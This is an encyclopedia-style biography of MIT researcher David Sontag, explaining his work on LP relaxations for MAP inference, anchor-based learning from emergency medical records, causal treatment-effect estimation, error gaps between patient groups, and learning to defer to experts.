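# David Sontag: from probabilistic inference to clinical AI

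## Education and research on probabilistic inference, to 2011

David Sontag is a machine learning researcher, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and co-founder and chief executive of the medical records company Layer Health. He earned a bachelor's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005, then a master's (2007) and a doctorate (2010) at MIT. According to MIT IDSS's *David Sontag*, he was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research New England in 2010–11, taught at New York University from 2011 to 2016 and joined the MIT faculty in 2017. On *David Sontag's Home Page*, he reports being on partial leave from MIT for 2025 while running Layer Health. His exact title at MIT is a little unclear, because MIT EECS's *David Sontag* lists him as the Hermann L. F. von Helmholtz Professor, while MIT CSAIL's *David Sontag*, updated in April 2026, lists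 him as "Visiting Professor".

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical rule with adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a patient's test results, into an output, such as the chance of a disease. Training means setting those numbers from examples. Each example often has a label, which is the correct answer, such as whether the patient did have the disease, and training brings the model's outputs closer to the labels. An electronic health record is a hospital's digital file on a patient, with structured fields (diagnosis codes, lab values) and free-text notes. Sontag's later research is largely about training models on such records when labels are scarce. His student work dealt with inference, which means computing an answer from a model one already has.

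### From Berkeley to MIT

Sontag's degree at Berkeley was in computer science, according to the notice for his April 2010 talk at New York University, *Approximate Inference in Graphical Models using LP Relaxations*. In 2005, the year he graduated, he co-wrote *BLOG* with Milch, Marthi, the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell and others. BLOG is a formal language for defining probability models of worlds where it is not known in advance how many objects there are or which observations belong to the same object. For example, two blips on a radar screen might come from one aircraft or from two. The paper showed that inference algorithms exist for a large part of the language, though they are not necessarily fast.

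At MIT, Sontag first worked on computational biology with Bonnie Berger's group, including a probability model of the systematic errors in experiments that detect which proteins interact. He then joined Tommi Jaakkola, who supervised both of his theses. In the acknowledgments of his master's thesis, *Cutting Plane Algorithms for Variational Inference in Graphical Models* (2007), Sontag credits another MIT professor, David Karger, with setting the direction of the work by suggesting that he look for tools in the literature on cutting planes, a technique from combinatorial optimization.

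### Why the most probable setting is hard to find

A graphical model is a probability model of many variables, drawn as a network whose links show which variables depend directly on each other. In one of Sontag's test problems each variable is the angle of one amino acid's side chain, the group of atoms that sticks out from a protein's backbone, and links join amino acids that attract or repel each other. Each variable contributes a score for its own value and each link a score for the pair of values at its ends:

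$$f(x)=\sum_i \theta_i(x_i)+\sum_{ij}\theta_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The higher the total, the more probable the setting. MAP ("maximum a posteriori") inference means finding the most probable joint setting of all the variables.

Trying every setting of the variables is infeasible, since 100 yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ settings. A faster method exists for networks without cycles, but for arbitrary networks the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would prove P = NP and settle a major open question in computer science.

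Sontag's approach starts by turning the search into a geometry problem. It represents each setting as a point in a high-dimensional space, using a list of zeros and ones with an entry for every value a variable could take and for every pair of values two linked variables could take. A weighted average of these points describes a probability distribution over settings, and its entries are marginal probabilities, such as the chance that variable 3 is "yes". All the possible averages fill a solid with flat faces, called the marginal polytope, whose corners are the original settings. Because the score is linear in the entries, at least one corner always has the maximum score. MAP inference is therefore a linear program, the optimization of a linear score under linear constraints, and good solvers for linear programs have existed for decades.

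The list of entries stays fairly short, but the number of constraints needed to describe the polytope's faces typically grows exponentially with the size of the network. Sontag notes that, unless P = NP, no polynomial number of linear constraints can describe the polytope in general.

A linear programming relaxation makes a problem easier by replacing yes-or-no choices with fractions under linear constraints. The standard version for graphical models, the pairwise relaxation, requires each link's table of pair probabilities to agree with the probabilities of the two variables at its ends, but does not require all the tables to come from one joint distribution. The resulting polytope contains the marginal polytope but has extra corners with fractional entries. If the best corner has only whole-number entries, it is the exact MAP setting; otherwise, the relaxation gives only an upper bound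 on the best score.

### A triangle, and the constraint that fixes it

Suppose three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, are all linked to one another, and a setting of the variables scores one point for each pair that disagrees. Because each variable has only two possible values, at least two of the three must match, so the true best score is 2. Six of the eight settings reach it, and the other two (all yes and all no) score 0.

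The pairwise relaxation does better than is possible. It sets every variable to one half "yes" and gives each pair the following table of probabilities, shown here for A and B:

| | B yes | B no |
|---|---|---|
| A yes | 0 | ½ |
| A no | ½ | 0 |

Every row and column sums to one half, as the pairwise constraints require. All the weight is on disagreement, so each pair scores its full point and the total is 3. No real distribution can make all three pairs always disagree, because if A always differs from B and B always differs from C, then A and C always match.

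What the relaxation lacks is a rule about cycles. Walk around any cycle of yes-or-no variables and the value must flip an even number of times, because the walk ends on the value where it began. Around a triangle that allows at most two disagreements, so the marginal probabilities must satisfy

$$P(A\neq B)+P(B\neq C)+P(A\neq C)\le 2.$$

For the fractional answer, the left-hand side equals 3. In this example the left-hand side is also the score, so adding the constraint lowers the relaxation's maximum to 2, the true optimum.

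A large network has too many cycles to add a constraint for each, so a cutting-plane algorithm adds them only as needed. It solves the relaxation, looks for a cycle constraint that the solution violates, adds it, and solves again. To find a violated constraint, it uses a method that Barahona and Mahjoub devised for a graph-cutting problem in the 1980s. The method makes two sets of copies of the variables. The length of a step between linked variables is the probability that they disagree if the step stays within one set, and the probability that they agree if it switches sets. The algorithm then finds the shortest path from a variable's first copy to its second. A length below 1 means that a constraint is violated. In the triangle, a path that switches sets at all three steps has length 0.

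Cycle constraints already existed for yes-or-no variables. In December 2007, Sontag and Jaakkola's *New Outer Bounds on the Marginal Polytope* extended them to variables with many values by splitting each variable's values into two groups and applying the yes-or-no constraints to the groups. They tested the method on protein side-chain prediction, where each angle takes one of up to 45 values. An earlier method had solved the pairwise relaxation for 369 proteins and found the MAP setting for 339 of them, leaving 30 with fractional answers. Adding cycle constraints solved all 30, each in under 11.3 minutes. The constraints also improved estimates of marginal probabilities, cutting one standard method's average error from 0.33 to 0.15 on random ten-variable networks of intermediate coupling strength. The paper won an outstanding student paper award at NIPS, the machine learning conference now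 called NeurIPS.

Sontag and Jaakkola observed that a commercial integer programming solver also worked well on these protein problems, so their result was less decisive than it may sound. Their method also had to solve a full linear program at every round, which rules it out for much bigger models.

### Certified answers from message passing

The next paper, *Tightening LP Relaxations for MAP using Message Passing* (Sontag, Meltzer and colleagues, 2008), removed that bottleneck by working entirely with the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has. Each trial solution to the dual gives an upper bound on the best score.

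The bound is computed by maximizing each term of the score separately, even if the terms' best settings conflict, and adding up the maxima. This sum is never below the true best score. How close it comes depends on how the points are divided between variables and links. Points can be shifted from a link to a variable, or back, without changing any setting's total. Message passing is a series of such shifts, each of which uses only local information and never raises the bound.

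Along the way the algorithm reads off a complete setting and computes its actual score. If that score equals the bound, no other setting can beat it, and the algorithm stops with a proof that its answer is exact. If a gap remains, it adds a cluster, usually of three variables, and forces the link tables inside the cluster to come from one joint distribution. To judge a candidate cluster of three variables A, B and C, it computes

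$$d=\max b_{AB}+\max b_{BC}+\max b_{AC}-\max\,(b_{AB}+b_{BC}+b_{AC}),$$

where *b* is the score currently sitting on each link, and each maximum runs over the possible values of the variables involved. This is the gap between maximizing the links one at a time and maximizing them jointly, and adding the cluster will lower the bound by at least that much. For the triangle, the links separately give 3 and jointly give 2, so *d* is 1. The algorithm adds the clusters with the largest *d*, keeps all its earlier messages, and runs a further 20 rounds before checking again.

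| Task | Earlier message-passing methods | With added clusters | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-chain prediction, 30 hard proteins | 0 solved | 30 solved | 1 to 27 triplets each; 1 minute to 1 hour |
| Protein design, 97 problems | 2 solved | 96 solved | Median of 145 triplets; 9.7 hours on average, 11 days at most |
| Stereo vision, 10 versions of one model | 6 solved | The other 4 solved | Clusters based on squares of four pixels |

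Protein design, the most impressive of these, involves choosing amino acids that will be stable in a given three-dimensional shape. Most variables have up to 180 possible values, and a standard solver could solve even the basic linear program only for the smallest problems. The method failed only on the largest protein, where the computer ran out of memory. Sontag and colleagues also tested it on stereo vision, which estimates depth from a pair of photographs. On a small test image (116 by 154 pixels), they found that including every square from the start took about four times as long as choosing clusters carefully.

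"Solved" here means that the score and the bound agreed to within 0.0001. The energy function that scores a protein is an approximation, so the best setting under it may not be the one found in nature.

The paper won a best paper award at the 2008 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). In 2009, Sontag received a Google Fellowship in machine learning. His doctoral thesis, *Approximate inference in graphical models using LP relaxations* (2010), brought together the cycle constraints and the dual algorithms and won MIT's Sprowls award for the best doctoral theses in computer science.

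At that point, the evidence that so few clusters were enough was mostly empirical. In 2016, Adrian Weller, Mark Rowland and Sontag partly explained why, in work that Weller (2018) summarizes in a Cambridge lecture, *An Introduction to LP Relaxations for MAP Inference*. The pairwise relaxation is exact for yes-or-no networks in which every link rewards agreement, or would do so after swapping "yes" and "no" for some of the variables. If a network fits that description except for the links of a single variable, as the triangle does, the relaxation with all triplets is exact.

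### Parsing sentences

*Dual Decomposition for Parsing with Non-Projective Head Automata* (Koo, Rush and colleagues, 2010) applied the approach to a language problem, dependency parsing, which means working out which word in a sentence modifies which. Sontag was one of the paper's five authors. Dependency parsing is also NP-hard with realistic scores.

Dual decomposition splits a hard problem into parts that are easy to solve separately, then adjusts their scores and solves them again until the answers agree. The parsing work was new in using larger parts than the 2008 paper, where each part was a variable, a link or a small cluster. One part was to choose the best modifiers for each word, with no guarantee that the result formed a proper tree, and the other was to find the best tree under simpler scores. Each could be solved with a fast, textbook algorithm. Once the two answers match, the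 parse is provably optimal.

The relaxation gave exact answers on over 98% of test sentences for many of the languages, taking between 0.021 and 0.295 seconds per sentence. But when Koo and colleagues replaced the trained scores with random ones, on ten-word problems, the share of exact answers fell to 35.6% for their simpler model and 6.8% for the richer one. They suspected that their training procedure tends to produce problems that are easy to solve exactly. The paper won a best paper award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Sontag, Jaakkola and Amir Globerson described the general technique in a tutorial chapter, *Introduction to Dual Decomposition for Inference* (2010).

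### What became of this work, and the year at Microsoft

Sontag returned to the subject at least once after leaving MIT. Testing every triplet does not help when the troublesome cycles are long, and in 2012 Sontag, Choe and Li gave a fast way to find them in *Efficiently Searching for Frustrated Cycles in MAP Inference*. In *Tighter relaxations for MAP-MRF optimization via Singleton Arc Consistency*, Lev-Ran, Arkhipov and Kolmogorov (2026) still describe adding clusters as a prominent approach to MAP inference and compare their own technique with the 2012 search. Their technique consistently finds bounds that are as good or better.

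MAP inference was a leading approach in computer vision before deep learning, when researchers designed the scores by hand, but it has since become less important. Lev-Ran and colleagues point out that graphical models now more often serve as one component attached to a neural network, for example in stereo matching or protein design.

By 2010, Sontag had begun to work on subjects outside his thesis. He worked on medical informatics and information retrieval, the study of how to search large collections of documents, at Microsoft Research New England, according to the speaker's note for a talk he gave there on his thesis work. Medical data became his main subject after he moved to New York University in 2011.

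## New York University and learning from medical records, 2011 to 2016

At New York University (NYU), Sontag was an assistant professor of computer science and data science at the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. He moved from general inference to medicine over several years. In 2011 he was still publishing theory, including a paper with Dan Roy on how hard inference is in a standard model of text. By July 2012 he had co-written a workshop paper on clinical notes with Steven Horng, an emergency physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and later a co-founder of Layer Health. He also continued to work on theory. ML Anthology's page *Sontag, David* lists his papers at machine learning venues. All three from 2015 are about inference or language models, and three of the five from 2016 are about medical records.

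This research depended on access to patient data. According to a biography from these years on neurotech.nyc, Sontag partnered with the emergency medicine informatics lab at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital system NYU Langone and the health insurer Independence Blue Cross.

In 2014 Sontag received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, according to his biography for OHDSI, a health data research network. MIT IDSS also lists faculty awards from Google, Facebook and Adobe, without dates. Sontag had received the Google award by December 2012, when he acknowledged it in a paper. Outside medicine, he co-wrote *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (2016), which describes a model that builds its representation of each word from the word's characters.

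### Plenty of records, few labels

A large emergency department produces tens of thousands of records a year, but few contain a reliable, machine-readable statement of what was wrong with the patient. Billing codes come closest, but they are often inaccurate and typically arrive too late to help during the visit. Much of the useful information is in free-text notes, so getting a good label usually requires chart review, in which nurses or other trained staff read a patient's record to extract specific facts.

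Phenotyping here means working out from a medical record which conditions a patient has. In *Electronic medical record phenotyping using the anchor and learn framework* (2016), Sontag's doctoral student Yoni Halpern, with Horng and colleagues, pointed out that projects built on chart review tend to cover only one or two conditions at a time. Labeling the records once is also not enough, because a model trained at one hospital often does poorly at another without changes or local retraining.

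### Anchor words

The idea behind Sontag's answer first appeared in his work on ordinary text. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. A news article might be 70% politics and 30% economics. The algorithm must infer the topics from the words alone, and finding the most likely topics is NP-hard even when there are only two.

*A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012), which Sontag co-wrote, appeared at a conference in 2013. It assumes that every topic has at least one anchor word, a word that never comes from any other topic. If "shortstop" is an anchor for baseball, a document containing it must be at least partly about baseball, whereas one containing "bat" could be about baseball or animals. Three of the researchers had already shown that topics can be learned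 in polynomial time under this assumption, but their first algorithm had to solve a linear program for every word in the vocabulary and was too slow to use.

The new algorithm starts by counting how often each pair of words appears in the same document, then turns each word's counts into a list of probabilities. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space. With unlimited data, the anchor words' points are the corners of a solid, and every other word's point is a weighted average of those corners. To find the corners, the algorithm takes the point farthest from the origin, then repeatedly adds the point farthest from the flat surface through the origin and the points already chosen.

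It then finds the weights on the corners that best reproduce each remaining word's point. If the point for "bat" is 0.8 times the baseball corner plus 0.2 times the animal corner, then 80% of the uses of "bat" belong to baseball. These weights give the chance of a topic given a word, and Bayes' rule converts them into the chance of a word given a topic.

Arora and colleagues compared the algorithm with Gibbs sampling, a standard method that repeatedly makes random guesses at each word's topic. On synthetic documents, one version took 33 to 50 seconds for every collection size they tried, and the new methods were at least ten times as fast as Gibbs sampling overall. The results were of comparable quality on 295,000 *New York Times* articles. Gibbs sampling predicted unseen documents slightly better, and the new algorithm's topics were more coherent but overlapped more. Gibbs sampling was more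 accurate on small collections.

Real topics do not always have anchor words. When Arora and colleagues generated documents from realistic topics, some error remained even with unlimited data. Adding an artificial anchor word to each topic cut the error almost to zero, which suggests that the error came from missing anchor words.

### How anchor and learn works

In medicine, the hidden variable is a patient's condition instead of a document's topic, and a doctor can supply the anchors. An anchor here is an observation in a record that almost guarantees a condition when present but is often absent in patients who have it. For example, the phrase "from nursing home" is a good anchor for living in a nursing home, but staff describe the same fact in many other ways, so a search for the phrase alone would miss many residents.

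Sontag's group introduced the method in 2014, in *Using Anchors to Estimate Clinical State without Labeled Data*, and developed it further in the 2016 paper. It makes two assumptions:

1. If the anchor is present, the patient has the condition.
2. Once it is known whether the patient has the condition, nothing else in the record helps to predict whether the anchor is there.

After a physician has chosen the anchors, the software deletes them from the records, along with three words on either side of any anchor in the notes. It then trains a classifier to predict from what is left whether a record originally had the anchor. This needs no chart review, because the software knows what it deleted. The last step converts the prediction into a probability for the condition itself:

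$$P(\text{condition}\mid\text{record})=\frac{P(\text{anchor}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{anchor}\mid\text{condition})}$$

Here "record" means everything except the anchor. By the first assumption, only true cases have the anchor, so the chance of seeing it is the chance of the condition times the share of true cases that have the anchor. By the second assumption, that share is the same for every patient, so dividing the chance of seeing the anchor by it gives the chance of the condition.

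Suppose an anchor appears in 40% of true cases and the classifier gives a patient a 0.2 probability of having it. The probability that the patient has the condition is then 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Out of 100 patients with similar records, 20 would have the anchor, and if those 20 are 40% of the true cases, there must be 50 true cases.

Strictly, 0.5 is the probability before checking for the anchor. If the anchor is present, the method sets the score to 1. If it is absent, 30 true cases remain among 80 patients, so the probability is 0.375. Halpern and colleagues used the simpler figure, here 0.5, for patients without the anchor, which does not change how those patients rank against one another.

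The method also estimates the 40%, by averaging the classifier's predictions on a separate set of records that have the anchor. This estimate is accurate only if the rest of each record makes the condition fairly obvious. Otherwise the average is too low, so the corrected probabilities are too high.

### When an assumption is false

If the anchor also appears in 5% of patients without the condition, the first assumption fails. A patient who certainly does not have the condition then gets a prediction of 0.05, which the correction raises to 0.125. Most patients still rank in the right order, but patients who have the anchor but not the condition all get a score of 1.

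If the second assumption fails, even the order of the patients can be wrong. For example, the anchor might be a drug that doctors give to 60% of older patients with the condition but only 20% of younger ones, for an average of 40%. If an older and a younger patient each have a 50% chance of having the condition, the classifier predicts 0.3 and 0.1, and the correction gives 0.75 and 0.25. The scores differ because the classifier has partly learned who gets the drug instead of who is ill.

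### The emergency department study

Halpern and colleagues used all 273,174 visits to the Beth Israel Deaconess emergency department from 2008 to 2013. One emergency physician chose anchors for 42 conditions, spending about ten minutes on each. To test eight of them, the researchers used the department's computer system to ask physicians questions such as "Do you think this patient has pneumonia?" at the end of a visit. They counted the top two answers on a five-point scale as yes.

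The table gives each classifier's AUC, the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Condition | Patients with physician labels | AUC at triage | AUC at end of visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 62,589 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Nursing home resident | 36,256 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Suspected heart problem | 17,258 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
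| Weakened immune system | 12,857 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Pneumonia | 9,934 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Septic shock | 6,867 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Active cancer | 4,091 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Taking anticoagulants | 1,082 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The researchers trained the anchor classifiers on 200,000 patients without physician labels and, for comparison, ordinary classifiers on 5,000 patients with labels. Cancer and anticoagulant use had too few labels to compare. The anchor classifiers did better on five of the other six conditions, all except nursing home residence. The gap was widest early in the visit, when a warning is most useful.

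These results show that a few minutes of a doctor's time and a large set of unlabeled records can replace several thousand labels. They do not show that anchors are better than labels, because the anchor classifiers had 40 times as many patients to learn from. They also do not test the correction formula, because AUC measures only ranking.

The classifiers learned cues that nobody had specified. The diabetes classifier learned the abbreviations "DM2" and "DMII". The classifier for allergic reactions counted a note that the patient had no hives as evidence of a reaction, because doctors tend to record the absence of hives only when they suspect an allergy.

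To use the method at other hospitals, Halpern and colleagues proposed sharing the anchors and having each hospital train classifiers on its own records. This is sensible, but they could not test it because they had data from only one hospital. They were already running all 42 classifiers on every emergency patient, for purposes such as decision support and finding people eligible for research, but had not yet measured the effect on care.

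Other researchers took up the idea. Zhang, Ajmal and colleagues, for instance, proposed another way to train a classifier from an anchor and unlabeled patients. But labels are still scarce, and *RELEAP* (2026) describes labels from chart review as slow and costly to obtain.

### Several conditions at once

Separate classifiers are poorly suited to questions such as what else a patient might have. This matters because a doctor who finds a kidney stone may stop looking and miss a urinary tract infection that needs immediate treatment.

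In *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis* (2015), Halpern, Horng and Sontag estimated how often conditions occur together from how often their anchors do. Probabilities estimated separately for each pair of conditions can contradict each other, like the three pairs in the triangle that all disagree. To prevent this, they drew on Sontag's thesis work and required the estimates to lie inside the marginal polytope or a relaxation of it, such as the one with his 2007 cycle constraints. Tighter relaxations gave better estimates.

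In *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models* (2016), Halpern, Horng and Sontag then dropped the assumption that anchors never give false positives, but their method required the anchors' error rates to be known. One way to estimate these rates is to ask physicians about a small number of patients. They tested a joint model of 23 conditions on 5,000 patients who had at least two of them, hiding one condition and using the model to predict it from the record and the other conditions. The model was right 68% of the time, compared with 54% for separate classifiers and 71% for the same kind of model trained on the labels treated as correct. Those labels were billing codes, which the researchers considered good enough only for comparing methods.

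As the model fit the records better during training, its predictions got worse, because its hidden variables stopped matching the conditions they were supposed to represent. Adding a second training goal, predicting the anchors, prevented this. Beth Israel Deaconess added the system to its emergency department records, where doctors could confirm or reject each suggested condition and get updated suggestions.

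### Disease stages and a graph of symptoms

Wang, Sontag and Wang (2014) also used anchors in *Unsupervised Learning of Disease Progression Models*, a study of how chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, develops. It covered 3,705 patients and 34,976 visits. In their model, each patient moves forward through six hidden stages at their own pace, and later stages make other illnesses more likely. The only inputs were the 264 most common diagnosis codes and anchors for the other illnesses. Without the anchors, the results were harder to interpret. Some of what the model learned was already well known, such as a link between kidney disease and anemia. But the researchers could not check the stages because no record contains a patient's true stage, and they left validation by physicians to future work.

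The last major project from these years reused the records of the 273,174 emergency visits. In *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017) set out to learn automatically which diseases cause which symptoms. Experts had spent about fifteen person-years building one earlier knowledge base of this kind by hand. The paper came out after Sontag had moved to MIT.

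The researchers searched the records for 156 diseases and 491 symptoms, skipping mentions such as "no fever", and fitted three models. The best was a "noisy-OR" graphical model, in which each disease a patient has gets an independent chance to cause each symptom:

$$P(\text{symptom})=1-(1-l)\prod_j f_j$$

The product runs over the patient's diseases, *f* is the chance that a disease fails to cause the symptom (a low *f* means a strong link in the graph), and *l* is the chance that the symptom appears for some other reason. If flu fails to cause a fever 20% of the time, mononucleosis fails 50% of the time and *l* is 0.1, a patient with both has a fever with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.91.

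Simpler models that handle one disease at a time made mistakes such as listing bone loss as a symptom of shingles, because both are common in old age. The noisy-OR model partly avoids this by fitting all the diseases together, so another disease in the same record can account for the bone loss.

Physicians then rated the suggested links without knowing which model they came from. When the cutoff was set to find 60% of the links that physicians accepted, 85% of noisy-OR's suggestions were correct. When it was set to find 50%, 87% of noisy-OR's suggestions were correct, compared with 80% for naive Bayes, a simpler model based on how often pairs of diseases and symptoms occur together. Noisy-OR could also find more of the accepted links than a graph that Google had built with extensive expert review for its health search results.

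These figures are somewhat generous. A link counted as correct even if the physician thought the disease only rarely causes the symptom, and the 60% is a share of the links that the models or Google suggested, not of all the links that exist. One physician did most of the rating, although a second, who checked 15 diseases, largely agreed. The text search was also crude and missed the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, because staff spelled it in so many ways that no single spelling appeared ten times. Rotmensch and colleagues recommended that a clinician review the links before use. They described the links only as possible causal relationships, because records alone cannot rule out hidden factors that affect both a disease and a symptom.

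## MIT and the Clinical Machine Learning Group, from 2017

Sontag joined MIT in January 2017 as an assistant professor in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and in the Institute for Medical Engineering and Science. According to MIT IDSS, he also held the Hermann L. F. von Helmholtz Career Development Professorship at the institute and was a principal investigator at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. He is also a principal investigator at the Jameel Clinic, MIT's center for machine learning in health.

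He received tenure as an associate professor in 2018 and was one of seven engineers listed in MIT News' *The tenured engineers of 2018* (2018). In February 2022, MIT EECS announced his promotion to full professor, effective July 1. He and Peter Szolovits won an MIT teaching award for developing the online course Machine Learning for Healthcare.

Sontag's Clinical Machine Learning Group aims to create algorithms that solve real clinical problems and to find rigorous methods that could make machine learning safe to use in high-stakes settings, according to its *About the Lab*. The promotion notice lists four obstacles that he works on: scarce labels, messy data, the limits of causal conclusions from health records, and building appropriate trust in AI advice. He had worked mostly on scarce labels at NYU, but causal conclusions and trust became much more prominent in his work at MIT.

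### Estimating what a treatment does

Predicting which patients will recover is not enough to determine which drug a doctor should prescribe. Past records show how patients did with and without a drug, but doctors chose who got it. If their reasons for that choice also affect the outcome, the comparison is distorted, a problem called confounding.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases:

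| Patients who recovered | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Everyone | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both severe and mild cases. Overall, though, it appears to lower the rate by 14 points, because most of the patients who took it were severely ill. Comparing patients of the same severity removes this distortion. Real records contain dozens of variables, so exact matches are rare and a model has to estimate the missing comparisons.

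Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, proposed a way to do this with neural networks. The paper appeared at a conference in 2017. Uri Shalit and Fredrik Johansson were both postdocs with Sontag. They wanted to estimate the effect for a patient with characteristics *x*:

$$\tau(x)=E[Y_1-Y_0\mid x]$$

Here *Y*₁ is the outcome with the treatment and *Y*₀ the outcome without it. No patient's record contains both, so there are no labels for the effect itself.

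A simple approach is to train one model on treated patients and another on untreated ones, then subtract their predictions. But in the example, the first model would be trained on few mild cases and the second on few severe ones, so each would be unreliable where the other has plenty of data.

The 2017 method uses one network whose first layers learn from all the patients to turn each patient's record into a list of numbers, called a representation. The network then splits into two branches, which predict the outcome with and without treatment. Each patient's data trains only the branch that matches whether that patient was treated. In an earlier version, the treatment was one more input to a single branch, and its influence could be lost among the other inputs.

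Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the distance between the treated and untreated groups' representations. The reason for the penalty is an upper bound on the average squared error of the estimated effect:

$$\text{effect error}\le 2\,(E_0+E_1+B\,D-2\sigma^2)$$

*E*₀ and *E*₁ are the average squared errors in predicting the observed outcomes of untreated and treated patients. *D* is the distance between the two groups' representations, *B* is a scaling constant, and *σ*² reflects randomness in the outcomes that no model could predict.

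To prove the bound, Shalit and colleagues imagined a "topsy-turvy" world in which doctors make the opposite choice for every patient. An accurate estimate of the effect needs good predictions in both worlds, but there is data from only one. The more similar the network's representations of the two groups are, the less its accuracy can drop in the other world. In a randomized trial the groups already have the same distribution, so *D* is zero.

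The network could also make *D* zero by erasing severity from the representation, which would bring the confounding back. The theorem excludes this by requiring that different patients have different representations.

The first test used 747 children from a trial of home visits by specialists. An earlier researcher had removed a biased subset of the treated children, so that the treated and untreated groups differed, and had simulated the outcomes, so that the true effects were known. On children whose outcomes were not used in training, the typical error was 0.76 with the full method, 0.95 without the distance penalty, 2.1 for the group's earlier network and 2.3 for the best other method. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from the penalty.

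The second test used real data on job training and measured the average loss from training only the people a model expected to benefit. The new method scored 0.21 with or without the penalty. Causal forests, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.20, and logistic regression scored 0.23 to 0.24. This was a weak test of the penalty because only the randomized participants, whose groups were already balanced, could be used for scoring.

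The method also assumes that the records include every confounder. If the hospital in the example had not recorded severity, researchers would see only the bottom row of the table, which would not show that the drug works. Shalit and colleagues said explicitly that data cannot test this assumption. Researchers have to judge it from what they know about how doctors chose treatments. The method also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of getting either treatment.

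The group's *Research* page describes later work on detecting unreliable analyses. Michael Oberst, a doctoral student, led a 2020 paper on identifying the patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. Zeshan Hussain, an MD/PhD student, led work on checking results from records against available trial data. This check can expose a hidden confounder when the results disagree, but it cannot rule one out.

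### Why a model makes more mistakes for some groups

A model can also be accurate on average but much less accurate for women, for example, or for one ethnic group. In 2018 the usual response was to constrain the model until its error rates were more equal, which often made it less accurate. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) argued that this is hard to justify in medicine and that researchers should first find out what causes the gap. Irene Chen was a doctoral student in the group.

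They split the gap between two groups' error rates into three parts:

$$\text{gap}=|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)|$$

| Part | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (*N*) | Error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded variables | Measuring more variables |
| Bias (*B*) | Error because this type of model cannot fit the true pattern | A more flexible model |
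| Variance (*V*) | Error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training data | More training examples, especially from the group with fewer |

"Bias" here has its statistical meaning, not prejudice. If only the noise differs between groups, a model using the same variables can close the gap only by predicting less accurately than it could for at least one group. More examples or better variables can reduce the gap while also improving accuracy.

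In a test on census data, the model predicted whether people earned over $50,000. It missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and this gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. But Chen and colleagues estimated that some of the gap would remain even with unlimited data. It was widest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. More detailed job categories might narrow the gap in that group.

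They also predicted deaths in intensive care from notes on 25,879 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The predictions had very different error rates for Hispanic and Black patients, though the two groups had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%). Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Some of the gaps between groups narrowed with more training data.

The researchers collected no new data. They trained on samples of different sizes and extrapolated, so they suggested a benefit from adding variables but did not demonstrate it. Noise and bias are also hard to measure separately because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, both are defined relative to the best possible classifier, which is typically not available. The analysis takes the labels as given, so it cannot correct for labels that reflect past discrimination.

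### Learning to defer

Another way to handle a model's weak spots is learning to defer, which means training the model to decide which cases to answer and which to leave to a person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a "rejector", which decides whether to use that prediction or ask the expert. Hussein Mozannar was another of Sontag's doctoral students.

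If all mistakes are equally serious, the best rule is to defer to the expert whenever they are more likely than the classifier to be right. An obvious method is to train the classifier first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare the two. This works with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but a limited model can use up its capacity on cases that the expert would handle anyway. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the expert is always right on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier trained on both groups fits neither well, but one trained only on the smaller group can do well on it.

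Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training example it needs the correct label *y* and the expert's answer *m*, and it minimizes

$$L=-\log p_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

where the *p*'s are the model's scores, which add up to 1 over all the labels and "defer". The first term rewards a high score for the correct label. The second applies only when the expert was right, and rewards a high score for deferring.

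Suppose that, for a certain kind of X-ray, the chance of pneumonia is 70% and a radiologist is right 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the scores are 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 for pneumonia, 0.3/1.9 = 0.16 for no pneumonia and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for deferring. Deferring has the highest score, so the radiologist decides. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing this loss leads to the best rule if the model is flexible enough to represent it.

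That proof does not cover limited models, which are the main reason to train the two functions together. *Who Should Predict?* (2023), by Mozannar, Lang and others including Sontag, studied this case for simple linear classifiers and rejectors. It showed that finding the best pair is computationally hard and that existing methods can fail. It also introduced a new loss function and an exact algorithm based on integer programming, which had competed with Sontag's own methods on proteins in 2007.

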